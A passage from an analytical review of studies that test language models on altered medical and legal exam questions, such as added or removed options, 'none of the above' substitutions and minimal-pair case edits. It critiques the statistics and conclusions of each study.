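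Guo and colleagues interpret the falls in accuracy as a sign that competing answers confuse models. Partial knowledge is a more ordinary explanation for the part of the falls that chance doesn't explain. A model may be able to rule out three distractors but not the fourth, so each distractor added back may be one it can't rule out. GPT-5.2 had a 4.5% error rate with one distractor. If each of the four distractors had separately carried that risk, its accuracy would have fallen to 83.2%, but it fell much less.

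The drop beyond what chance predicts is larger on harder material. Guo and colleagues ran the same test on real cases from the Clinical Challenges series of the medical journal *JAMA*. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 90.0% with two options to 78.5% with four, where chance predicts 85.0%. Telling models to reason step by step did not reduce the accuracy they lost with each added option, on either the exam questions or the real cases.

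In law, extra options lowered scores far more. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), the source of the law-school questions that Lou and Shin distorted, includes a special set of 385 questions. Each question lists five legal statements and asks which are correct, and each option is a combination, such as "i, iii and v". The statements stayed the same while the number of options rose from 4 to 32, which covers every possible combination.

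| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% | 44.1% | 36.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| o3-mini | 50.0% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% |
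| Guessing | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

From Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on four options, the formula for chance predicts 59.5% on 32, but the actual score is 35.6%. Fan and colleagues suspect that guessing and reliance on misleading cues caused the fall, but the way they built the options may be enough to explain it. A model that can reliably judge only two or three of the five statements can often eliminate every wrong combination when there are four options, but with 32 it has to judge all five correctly.

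Suppose a model judges each of the five statements correctly 81.3% of the time, independently of the others, and picks the option that best matches its judgements, choosing at random between ties. It would get all five right 35.6% of the time, which matches Gemini's score on 32 options. Its expected scores on 4, 8 and 16 options would be 71%, 56% and 44%, compared with Gemini's actual 69%, 52% and 45%. The same method fits DeepSeek-V3 less well, predicting 52%, 35% and 23% when the actual scores were 59%, 36% and 29%. Nearly all of Gemini's drop could therefore occur without the longer list affecting its judgement of the law. The four-option score overstates how often a model judges all five statements correctly, as it would for a student.

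### Removing the options

Removing the answer options means a candidate has to produce an answer instead of recognising one. "May the lawyer tell the police?" can still be answered without options, but "Which of the following is most likely to be true?" cannot, so researchers have to drop or rewrite many exam questions before running this test.

The largest reported drop comes from *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin et al., 2025), which introduces FreeMedQA, a set of medical questions in both multiple-choice and free-response form. Without options, the accuracy of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B fell by an average of 39.43 percentage points. Losing the chance to guess among four options explains at most 25 points of that, and only for a model that knows nothing. Human accuracy also fell, by 22.29 points, so only the difference of about 17 points suggests that models depend on the options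 more than people do.

Newer models lose much less accuracy when the answer options are removed. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) tested both models on 162 cases from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.7% with the options and 88.9% without them. DeepSeek R1 fell from 86.4% to 80.9%. Neither drop was statistically significant.

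As with the changes of tone in *Green Shielding*, the small net losses are larger losses partly offset by gains. Gemini got 11 cases wrong only without the options and 8 wrong only with them. For DeepSeek, the figures were 14 and 5.

Bajwa and colleagues judged that 17 of Gemini's 18 free-response errors were clinically reasonable answers missing from the official key. Counting those as correct would raise its free-response score to 99.4%, well above its multiple-choice score, but they did not review its multiple-choice errors in the same way. The comparison is also weakened because both models ran inside the chat service of Perplexity, an AI search engine, and cited dozens of references per case. If they could search the web, they may have found information, or even the public questions themselves, that made the answer options less useful to them.

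How free answers are marked can also shift the result by several points. Bajwa and colleagues had clinicians mark them, usually one per answer, while larger studies use another model. In *From Small to Large* (2026), for instance, a model outside the twelve under test decides whether each free answer means the same as the official one. A strict judge rejects reasonable alternatives, which makes the options look more important than they are, while a lenient one accepts wrong answers and makes the options look less important.

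### Consistency across seven versions

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, combined several of these edits into a single test of reliability. They took questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU and gave each model seven versions of every question:

- the standard question
- the correct option moved to position D
- the options without letters
- Roman numerals instead of letters
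- an instruction to select the three incorrect options
- the correct option replaced with "None of the provided options"
- no options

The first measure, ReAcc, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions. It extends paired accuracy from two versions to seven. The second, ReCon, is the share of questions for which the model gives the same answer in all seven versions, right or wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer to all seven versions of every question scores zero on ReAcc and 100% on ReCon.

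| Model | Average accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 58.0% | 12.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.1% | 8.9% | 17.3% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% |

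Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same average accuracy, but their ReAcc scores differ by 8.5 points, so ReAcc measures something that average accuracy doesn't. Med42 beat the general model it was built from on both measures, while MedGemma did worse than Gemma on both. These results are more mixed than Cocchieri and colleagues' conclusion that medical training gives no gain in reliability.

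The gap between 84.4% and 58.0% for GPT-5-mini comes mostly from one version of the questions rather than from general instability. GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% when the correct option was missing and at least 80.8% on each of the other six versions. ReAcc can never exceed the score on the hardest version, so 58.0% is close to the maximum possible, 64.1%. If the model's errors had been independent across the seven versions, its ReAcc would have been only about 29%. The model evidently tends to fail on the same questions each time, as one would expect from gaps in knowledge. Running each version only once and keeping the models' reasoning short probably also lowered the scores.

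MedGemma-4B's results are another reason to doubt the collapse that Sadanandan and Behzadan reported. The model scored 64.6% on the standard questions and at least 60.1% on each of three altered versions, in which the correct option was moved to D, the letters were removed, or the letters were replaced with Roman numerals. The model chose D least often in the earlier study, so moving the correct answer there should have exposed any strong position bias. However, the model wrote out its reasoning in ReMedQA, which may have helped. Its ReAcc is very low mainly because it scored 5.9% on the version without the correct option.

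ReMedQA also provides a second estimate of how removing the answer options affects accuracy. GPT-5-mini fell from 90.6% to 85.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 88.9% to 84.6%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 87.1% to 83.3%, but MedGemma-4B improved from 64.6% to 69.9%. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that incorrect options hinder small models.

Lenient marking is another possible reason. Up to 10% of free answers matched none of the original options, and a second model decided whether these were valid. A medical expert checked 200 of these decisions and found 81% fully correct and another 7% partly acceptable. Cocchieri and colleagues had also removed the questions that make no sense without options. Even so, the losses of 4 to 5 points in ReMedQA and 2 to 6 in the comparison by Bajwa and colleagues suggest that the 39-point drop is specific to older models and one particular test.

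### Answering without the stem

When Singh and colleagues hid the whole stem and showed GPT-4o only the four answer options, it scored 37.34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With no case to apply medical knowledge to, the model may have remembered the questions from its training data or inferred something from the options themselves.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried to tell these explanations apart by testing four models on three general question sets, including MMLU. The models, which included Llama-2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, are now long out of date. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, the model scored higher, by up to 33 points, than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter.

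To test for memorisation, Balepur and colleagues restored the question stem and made the options useless by omitting them, leaving them blank or printing the correct text four times. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could then do well. Just one result beat the baseline, and only barely. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the letters, but little evidence about whether they had memorised the text. A model that had seen the correct answer's wording in training could recognise it among the original options and still fail this test, where all four options look the same.

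Two further experiments support the view that the models draw inferences from the options. In one, the models saw a single option at a time and judged whether it was correct. On two of the three question sets they did worse than when they saw all the options together, so they must have been comparing them. In the other, the models guessed the missing question from the options and then answered their own guess, which worked about as well as choosing directly. Balepur and colleagues read 43 of Llama-2's successful guesses on science questions and found that 42% had the same meaning as the original question. Reconstructing a question from four possible answers takes some knowledge of the subject, so a model that scores above chance without seeing the question is not always using a crude shortcut.

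Although the stem of a medical exam question often holds a long case history, Cocchieri and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini scored 44.1% on MedQA from the options alone, GPT-OSS-120B 39.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38.8%. All three scored about 50% on the medical parts of MMLU. They call these shortcuts fragile because no model answered every version correctly for more than 5% of MedQA questions. This argument is weak because one version removes the correct option, and nobody could tell that it was missing without knowing the question.

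None of these tests fully rules out that models remember the wording. Griot and colleagues addressed this problem by writing exam questions about an imaginary organ, the Glianorex, so that no model could have learned the answers from real medical texts.

A model's score without the stem also doesn't show that it ignores the stem when it has one. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on standard questions roughly doubles when the stem is included. More practically, a question whose options reveal the answer can't test whether the model used the facts. The Roth question may be one of these. A candidate who saw only its options might reject D because of the word "never" and choose C, the correct answer, because it is the most carefully qualified. The version with the planned killing has the same options but its answer is B, so a candidate who used that shortcut would get it wrong.

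## Replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers"

Replacing option C in the Roth question with "None of the other answers" doesn't change the lawyer's duty, but a candidate must now reject all three remaining options to get the mark. Of the seven versions in ReMedQA, the one with this replacement lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy the most. Several research teams treat such losses as evidence of pattern matching, but there are good reasons to doubt their assumption that a model reasoning about the case would lose no accuracy.

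### Origin of the method

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, proposed replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers" as a general way to separate reasoning from memory. The phrase is unrelated in wording or meaning to any particular question, so a memorised association can't lead a model to it. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, credit Kadavath and colleagues with making the substitution throughout MMLU in 2022. Others have since applied it to medical exams and, in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, to legal questions.

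Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested 16 models on 13,346 MMLU questions and on 950 university-entrance questions from Spain that had never been public. Replacing the correct option lowered average accuracy on MMLU in English from 65.9% to 30.3%. GPT-4o fell from 84% to 58%, o3-mini from 89% to 65% and GPT-3.5 from 66% to 9%. The average relative drop reported in the paper was 57%.

The unpublished questions are the better test of whether the models were recalling answers. If they had mostly been recalling answers to questions they had seen, their accuracy on unpublished ones should have held up, but it still fell by an average of 50%. The models may still have relied on looser associations between a topic and its usual answer, which they could learn from any textbook. The abstract also reports larger drops on questions in their original language than in translation, which would be expected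 if the models remembered the original text. However, the average drops in the body of the paper are slightly larger in translation, at 58.4% in Spanish and 56.9% in English for MMLU, and 50.2% in English and 49.8% in Spanish for the Spanish exam.

GPT-3.5's score of 9% is well below what guessing would yield, so it must have been avoiding "none of the other answers". Sánchez Salido and colleagues expected this because the phrase is common in exams but seldom correct, so a model relying on association would avoid it. If so, a low score partly reflects what a model has learned about exams, not just what it knows about the subject.

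### The test on medical questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in *JAMA Network Open*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied this edit to medical questions. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer for 68 of them. They then had six models answer both versions of those 68 questions, with an instruction to write out their reasoning.

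| Model | Correct, original | Correct, altered | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 57 (83.8%) | 8.8 | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 65 (95.6%) | 54 (79.4%) | 16.2 | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60 (88.2%) | 42 (61.8%) | 26.5 | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 (92.6%) | 40 (58.8%) | 33.8 | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 (85.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 36.8 | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 (80.9%) | 29 (42.6%) | 38.2 | 47.3% |

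The paper calls its drops in accuracy relative, but they are in percentage points. It also says DeepSeek-R1 answered 6 of 68 questions incorrectly, but the model got 11 of the altered questions wrong, which is 6 more than it got wrong in their original form.

The paper numbers its models, but its text and table assign numbers 3 to 5 differently. In the text, Claude loses 23 questions, Gemini 25 and GPT-4o 18, while the table's numbering gives Claude 18, Gemini 23 and GPT-4o 25. The text is more likely to be right, because the table sorts its rows by the size of the drop and someone may have renumbered them afterwards. The text also fits the earlier MMLU results, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 46 points and GPT-4o only 26. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* followed the table and reported that Claude had done best of the three.

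The confidence intervals, which should show how far chance might have shifted each drop, seem to have been calculated from a different set of questions. A drop measured on 68 questions must be a multiple of 1/68. The limits of a bootstrap interval would normally be multiples of 1/68 too, because the method repeatedly resamples those 68 questions. But every published limit is a multiple of 1/74. DeepSeek-R1's interval, for example, runs from 2.70 to 18.92 percentage points, or 2/74 to 14/74. Perhaps an earlier version of the test had 74 questions.

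Bedi and colleagues report that all six declines are statistically significant on the McNemar test, which compares the number of questions lost with the number gained. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is less certain because the paper reports only a net loss of six questions. On the exact form of the test, six questions lost and none gained gives a *p*-value of 0.03, but seven lost and one gained gives 0.07. The drops for the four weakest models are far too large for any of these corrections to change their significance.

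The 32 excluded questions matter more for other studies. If a clinician can't confirm that "none of the other answers" is right on nearly a third of MedQA questions, a researcher who makes the replacement automatically will sometimes mark a defensible answer as wrong.

### General and Polish exams

Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions from MMLU. One of their examples offers needle sizes of 18, 20, 22 and 24 gauge, where the next size becomes the natural choice once the correct one has gone. GPT-4o did most of the sorting, and it agreed with people on 72.4% of a 200-question sample. (The paper also gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.82, which is impossible, since that measure can't exceed the raw agreement.)

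Across 28 models, average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the correct answer. The paper describes the drop as consistently 30–50%, which is true of 20 of the 28 models if the range means percentage points. When the phrase replaced a wrong answer instead, average accuracy was 67.4%, so the phrase's presence alone lowered accuracy much less.

For comparison, Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna (2014), in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was correct. This 19.6-point drop is about half the models' drop of 38.8 points, but the comparison is rough because the students answered different questions.

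In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights on the Polish-language version of the LEK, the five-option final exam for medical graduates. The models had to answer with only a letter, without written reasoning. For questions that list several statements and offer combinations of them as options, Lasik and colleagues also removed the combinations and asked for every correct statement.

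| Model | Original | "None" correct | Original, with combinations | Naming every correct statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.3% | 52.8% | 84.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.4% | 12.6% | 73.7% | 50.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 75.7% | 10.2% | 65.6% | 29.5% |
| MediPhi | 33.5% | 61.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Judging each statement separately is similar to answering the "none" version, since in both cases the model can't simply pick the best-looking option. Llama lost 23 points on the statements but 66 when "none" was correct. The two groups of questions differ, but a gap that large suggests that Llama tends to avoid "none", beyond any difficulty it has rejecting wrong options. The same model did much better in the study by Bedi and colleagues, where it wrote out its reasoning and a clinician had screened the questions.

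Lasik and colleagues point out that MediPhi, a small medical model, improved because it chose "none" too readily. Its accuracy on the English version of the exam fell from 63.5% to 20.1%.

Contamination explains little of the drop in accuracy. Lasik and colleagues estimated what share of the questions from the 2015, 2020 and 2026 exams were in each model's training data, and the estimates were not clearly lower for 2026. For Qwen3.5-35B the estimates never exceeded 10.5%, but its accuracy on the LEK fell from 85.8% to 48.1%.

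### Models released in 2026

Newer models lose much less on MedQA. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) made this edit to 100 questions. Accuracy fell from 96% to 94% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 94% to 88% for GPT-5.5, from 96% to 89% for Grok 4.3 and from 92% to 82% for Claude Opus 4.8. The four models chose a wrong option on 8–16% of a larger sample of 300 altered questions, and on 25–41% of 200 altered questions from MedMCQA.

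Better models are probably only part of the explanation, because Afrasyab's instructions told the models that one option might say the answer was not listed and to choose it where appropriate. Afrasyab accepts that this makes the test easier. Also, no clinician screened the questions. If about a third were unsuitable, as in the earlier sample, the models must have been marked correct for choosing "none" on many questions where a doctor would not have confirmed that answer.

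### Should a model that reasons keep its score?

Bedi and colleagues argue that if models truly reason, their accuracy should stay the same because the clinical reasoning is unchanged, and that a decline would suggest pattern matching. But the altered question requires a model to decide that each remaining option is wrong, whereas the original requires it only to rank the correct option above the others.

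A model could always pick the correct option when it is listed and still fail to reject all the wrong ones when it is missing. Suppose a model scores 100% on the original four-option questions, but each distractor, judged on its own, has a 5% chance of seeming acceptable. After "none of the other answers" replaces the correct option, the model has to reject all three distractors, which it does on 0.95³, or 86%, of the questions. With a 10% chance per distractor, the figure is 73%. It would take a chance of about 19% to produce Llama-3.3-70B's fall from 55 correct answers to 29.

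Rejecting an option is even harder when the options differ in degree. Many medical questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the most appropriate next step, and the best of three poor steps may still be a defensible answer. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for exam writers, calls "none of the above" problematic where judgement is involved, because the candidate has to compare each option with everything not listed. In the Roth question, a candidate who thinks the task is to find the closest answer has a reason to choose D, which at least gives the right verdict.

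The differences between subjects fit this explanation. In the work by Tam and colleagues, the average drop was 18% in college mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and see that it is missing, and 66% in business ethics, where it has to compare the merits of the options. (The abstract gives 14.6% for mathematics and 48.1% for business ethics, possibly because it uses percentage points.)

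Accuracy also depends partly on whether the replacement option uses conventional exam wording. Although neither phrase contains information about the subject, changing "Answer not found" to "None of the above" raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 37.6% to 47.6% and a small Llama model's from 13.4% to 32.3%.

Tam and colleagues then fine-tuned another small Llama model on questions in which "none" was sometimes the correct answer and sometimes a distractor. Its accuracy when "none" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on standard questions barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.6%. Much of the original loss therefore came from how the model handled the format. Some of the gain came from the model choosing "none" more often, since its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was a distractor.

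Instructions also make a difference. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions and let models either abstain or choose one of the remaining options, at a penalty. To separate the ability to recognize that no option was valid from knowledge of mathematics, they looked at questions that each model had answered correctly in every run of the original test. When the instructions explained only the scoring, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of these questions. Adding an instruction to abstain if no option was valid reduced this to 9.1%. For the other five models in this comparison, the rate fell by between a third and a half. Raising the penalty had little effect.

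People also find such questions harder. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* concludes this from a mathematical analysis of idealised tests and says that virtually all published experiments agree. *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items* compared three versions of a test on 128 students and found that including the option made the test harder without significantly reducing its reliability. Nobody takes this as evidence that the students weren't reasoning. None of the human results comes from the questions given to the models, so they can't show how much a competent doctor's score would drop on the 68 MedQA questions.

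Reasoning models had the smallest drops in the medical study, which seems to support Bedi and colleagues. But *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, which covers 27 models and 15 question sets, found that reasoning models are especially good at working backwards from the answer options or eliminating unlikely ones. This edit rewards checking the options one by one, so the smaller drops could reflect better clinical reasoning, better exam technique, or both.

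### When every listed option is wrong

The best defence of the edit is that a clinician has to notice when no offered choice is right. A referral letter, for example, may suggest three diagnoses that are all wrong. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, found that models have trouble recognising the limits of their knowledge and identifying questions they cannot answer from the information given.

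Convention and ambiguous wording can't excuse all the failures. Even with the explicit instruction to abstain, GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 10.2% of the mathematics questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. Kim and Jung had filtered out questions where another option might be valid, though a few may have remained. On a filtered set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini's rate was 42.2%. A doctor who reliably picked the right answer when it was listed, but accepted a wrong one that often when it wasn't, would be unsafe.

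These failures are a good reason to run the test, but they don't justify inferring that models rely on pattern matching. A model may work out the right answer from the facts and then choose a wrong option when its own answer isn't listed. The error is then in how it uses its conclusion, and the size of the drop in accuracy can't show how it reached that conclusion.

It is also unclear how well the exam version predicts what a model would do in a clinic. Afrasyab also tested the same four models without answer options, deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Other models then judged whether each reply acknowledged the gap or answered confidently anyway. The figures below for these conversations exclude the judge made by the same company as the model being tested.

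| Model | Wrong option chosen, 300 altered MedQA questions | Overconfident reply, 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.7% | 33% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.3% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.7% | 8% |

The best and worst models on the exam questions swapped places in conversation. With only four models, this could be chance, and some of the shortened messages could still be answered safely. Missing information is also a different problem from a missing option. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) argues that recognising a missing answer and recognising an unanswerable question may be separate abilities. If so, a good score on the edited exam questions is weak evidence that a model will ask a patient for the detail it needs.

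A clinician also has to accept the right diagnosis when it is on the list. Neither Bedi and colleagues nor Afrasyab could measure whether models do this, because "none" was correct in every altered question, and a program that always chose it would have scored 100%. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested models on questions about long passages of text, some with the correct answer listed and some without. They offered "none of these" on every question and removed the correct answer from 40% of them. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong option on 10.3% of the questions whose correct answer had been removed, and "none" on 18.0% of the others.

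## Changing a decisive fact in a medical case

The studies below change a decisive fact about the patient rather than the answer options. Most use minimal pairs.

Researchers who change a decisive fact in a medical case are looking for a mistake that resembles the Einstellung effect in psychology, a fixation on a familiar solution when the problem needs a different one. In experiments that Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people who had practised one way of measuring out water with jars kept using it on puzzles that had a much simpler solution. Several research teams have applied the idea to language models, on the theory that training on medical text makes a model fixate on familiar answers, as practice made Luchins's subjects fixate on a familiar method.

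### How MedEinst alters a case

The largest of these tests comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*. It has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases, and the two cases in a pair have different correct diagnoses. The material comes from DDXPlus, a public collection of simulated patients that gives a probability for each possible diagnosis. Chen and colleagues began with 226,814 of its records and built the pairs in four steps:

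1. They kept only the records in which the correct diagnosis and its strongest rival were less than half a percentage point apart in probability.
2. A language model turned each record into a first-person account of the patient's symptoms and history.
3. A model compared the account with lists of typical findings for the two diseases and picked the most important phrase that fitted the correct diagnosis but not the rival. It then chose a finding of similar gravity from the rival's list and rewrote one sentence to include it, leaving everything else alone.
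4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the altered case. The pair stayed in the test if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis.

One pair describes a 22-year-old man with sudden, stabbing chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in deeply. He has shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. He smokes, and a relative has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The two versions differ only in one line of his own history.

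| | Original case | Altered case |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | Spontaneous pneumothorax | Deep vein thrombosis |
| Family history | Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax |
| Correct diagnosis | Spontaneous pneumothorax | Pulmonary embolism |

A deep vein thrombosis is a blood clot, usually in a leg. Part of the clot can break off and block an artery in the lungs, which is called a pulmonary embolism. In the paper's example, the model diagnosed a pneumothorax both times.

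The new diagnosis is probably the better one, but this edit settles the answer less conclusively than changing a past killing to a planned one does in the Roth question. The paper's explanation treats the earlier clot as ruling out a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which is too strong. A past clot makes an embolism more likely, but a pneumothorax is still possible, particularly in a young smoker with a family history. A doctor would order a scan to find out which the patient has.

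Four physicians checked a random sample of 1,500 pairs, 27.9% of the total. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each pair, such as whether both cases were plausible, whether the diagnoses were appropriate and whether the edit was minimal. According to the paper, a pair had to meet all seven criteria to pass, and 96.1% did. But only 94.3% met the hardest criterion, and the share that met all seven can't be higher than that. Either one of the figures is wrong or the standard was looser than the paper describes.

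The physicians rated finished pairs but did not take the test themselves. The paper reports no score for a doctor diagnosing the patients unaided, so it is unknown how many of the altered cases a competent doctor would get right.

### What the models did with the altered cases

The main measure in *MedEinst* is the bias trap rate. It covers only the pairs whose original case the model diagnosed correctly:

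- bias trap rate = (pairs where the model gets the original right and repeats that diagnosis on the altered case) / (pairs where it gets the original right)

A model can also fail on the altered case by giving a third diagnosis, an error the bias trap rate doesn't count. The table shows all three outcomes as counts per 100 pairs, converted from the published percentages.

| Model | Original right | Keeps the old diagnosis | Changes to the correct one | Gives another wrong one | Bias trap rate |
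|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 28 | 16 | 10 | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 33 | 11 | 10 | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 43.0% |

Claude had the lowest bias trap rate of the three models, but it was no better than GPT-5 at changing to the correct diagnosis. Among the pairs whose original case they got right, Claude and GPT-5 each changed correctly 29% of the time, and Gemini 20%. Claude's trap rate was lower because it more often moved to a third diagnosis that was also wrong.

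Chen and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that stronger models are more easily trapped because they have learned the usual patterns too well. They found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness. In the Qwen3 family, the trap rate was 54.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model but about 43% for the two larger ones. GPT-5 had the highest paired accuracy of the 15 models they tested.

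To find out why models failed, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning behind three models' errors, and human experts checked some of the classifications. In a little over a third of GPT-5's own errors, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive finding. In the rest of its errors, the model mentioned the finding but either analysed it too little or explained it away.

They also built a system around Qwen3-32B that looks up evidence to distinguish between candidate diagnoses and penalises any diagnosis whose expected findings are missing. Paired accuracy rose from 11.9% to 24.2%, mostly because the system diagnosed more of the original cases correctly (69.5%, up from 40.3%). When it got the original right, the system correctly changed its diagnosis for the altered case 35% of the time, compared with 29% for Qwen3-32B alone.

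### Near-tied diagnoses and lenient judges

The low scores on the original cases may result from how Chen and colleagues selected them. If the DDXPlus probabilities take all of a patient's findings into account, the two leading diagnoses were about equally likely, and even a perfect diagnostician would name the official one only about half the time. GPT-5's 54% would then be close to the maximum. The system built on Qwen3-32B scored 69.5%, which suggests that the findings distinguish the two diagnoses better than those probabilities imply, although it had first learned from 853 other cases in the same collection and may have picked up quirks of the simulated patients.

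A near tie also makes the trap rate harder to interpret. Models may have answered some of the originals correctly by guessing between two diagnoses, and guessing at random between them on each version would produce a trap rate of 50% without any fixation. But a near tie should also make the altered case easier. The edit removes evidence for one diagnosis and adds evidence for the other, so a model that weighs the evidence should usually switch to the new one.

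The model judges saw the new diagnosis and had to decide only whether the evidence made it plausible and likely, not whether it was now more likely than the old one. Each accepted pair needed two votes out of three, so on average the judges approved at least two thirds of the new diagnoses in the test. When the same three models had to find the diagnosis themselves, they gave the new one in only 20–29% of the pairs whose original they had got right. They may have missed evidence that they could recognise once given the answer, or they may have approved diagnoses that were merely possible.

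### Pairs written by clinicians

Newer models did much better on pairs that clinicians wrote. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) describes 217 pairs about pregnancy, childbirth and childhood illness. A three-person medical team wrote each case in the words of a patient or parent, then changed as few details as it could to make a different diagnosis correct. The changes included a new or more severe symptom, a different risk factor and different timing.

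GPT-5.4 got 77.4% of the originals right and both versions right in 57.6% of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.0% and 60.8%. The difference in paired accuracy is only seven pairs, and another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, marked the answers.

Adewuyi and colleagues report bias trap rates of about 26% for both models, but these aren't comparable with the rates in MedEinst because their formula counts any wrong answer on the altered case, while MedEinst counts only answers that give the old diagnosis. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would each have a rate of about 71% on the MedEinst pairs by Adewuyi and colleagues' formula. Better models probably explain some of the fall from 71% to 26%, but the clinicians also didn't select their cases for near-tied diagnoses.

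Many of the failures on the altered cases may be ordinary errors rather than fixation on the usual diagnosis. In one setup, where GPT-4o could consult reference texts, it got only the original case right in 61 pairs and only the altered case right in 36. Fixation could explain why the first number is larger, but it can't easily explain the 36, which look like ordinary errors. A similar number of the 61 may be ordinary errors too.

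### When a prescribing rule stops applying

Diagnosis depends on weighing probabilities, while many prescribing rules have explicit conditions. This makes prescribing rules more like professional duties such as Rule 1.6, whose exceptions also depend on the facts. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, wrote 467 questions from US and Australian drug-safety guidance, and experts checked every question. In 183 of them, a change in the patient's age, kidney function, pregnancy status or other circumstances determines whether a rule applies.

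The 28 models averaged 63.6% on the 284 ordinary questions and 45.1% on the other 183. The two sets contain different questions, so this gap isn't a true drop in accuracy. The 89 linked pairs give a better comparison, and on average the models got both versions right in 20.0% of them.

The table separates questions in which a safety rule applies from those in which a change in the patient means that it doesn't.

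| Model | Rule applies | Rule no longer applies | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.6% | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Average of 28 models | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

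Most models were better at giving a warning than at dropping one. MedGemma did better than Gemma on both tasks, but a large gap between the tasks remained. Three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not have this gap, so language models can avoid it.

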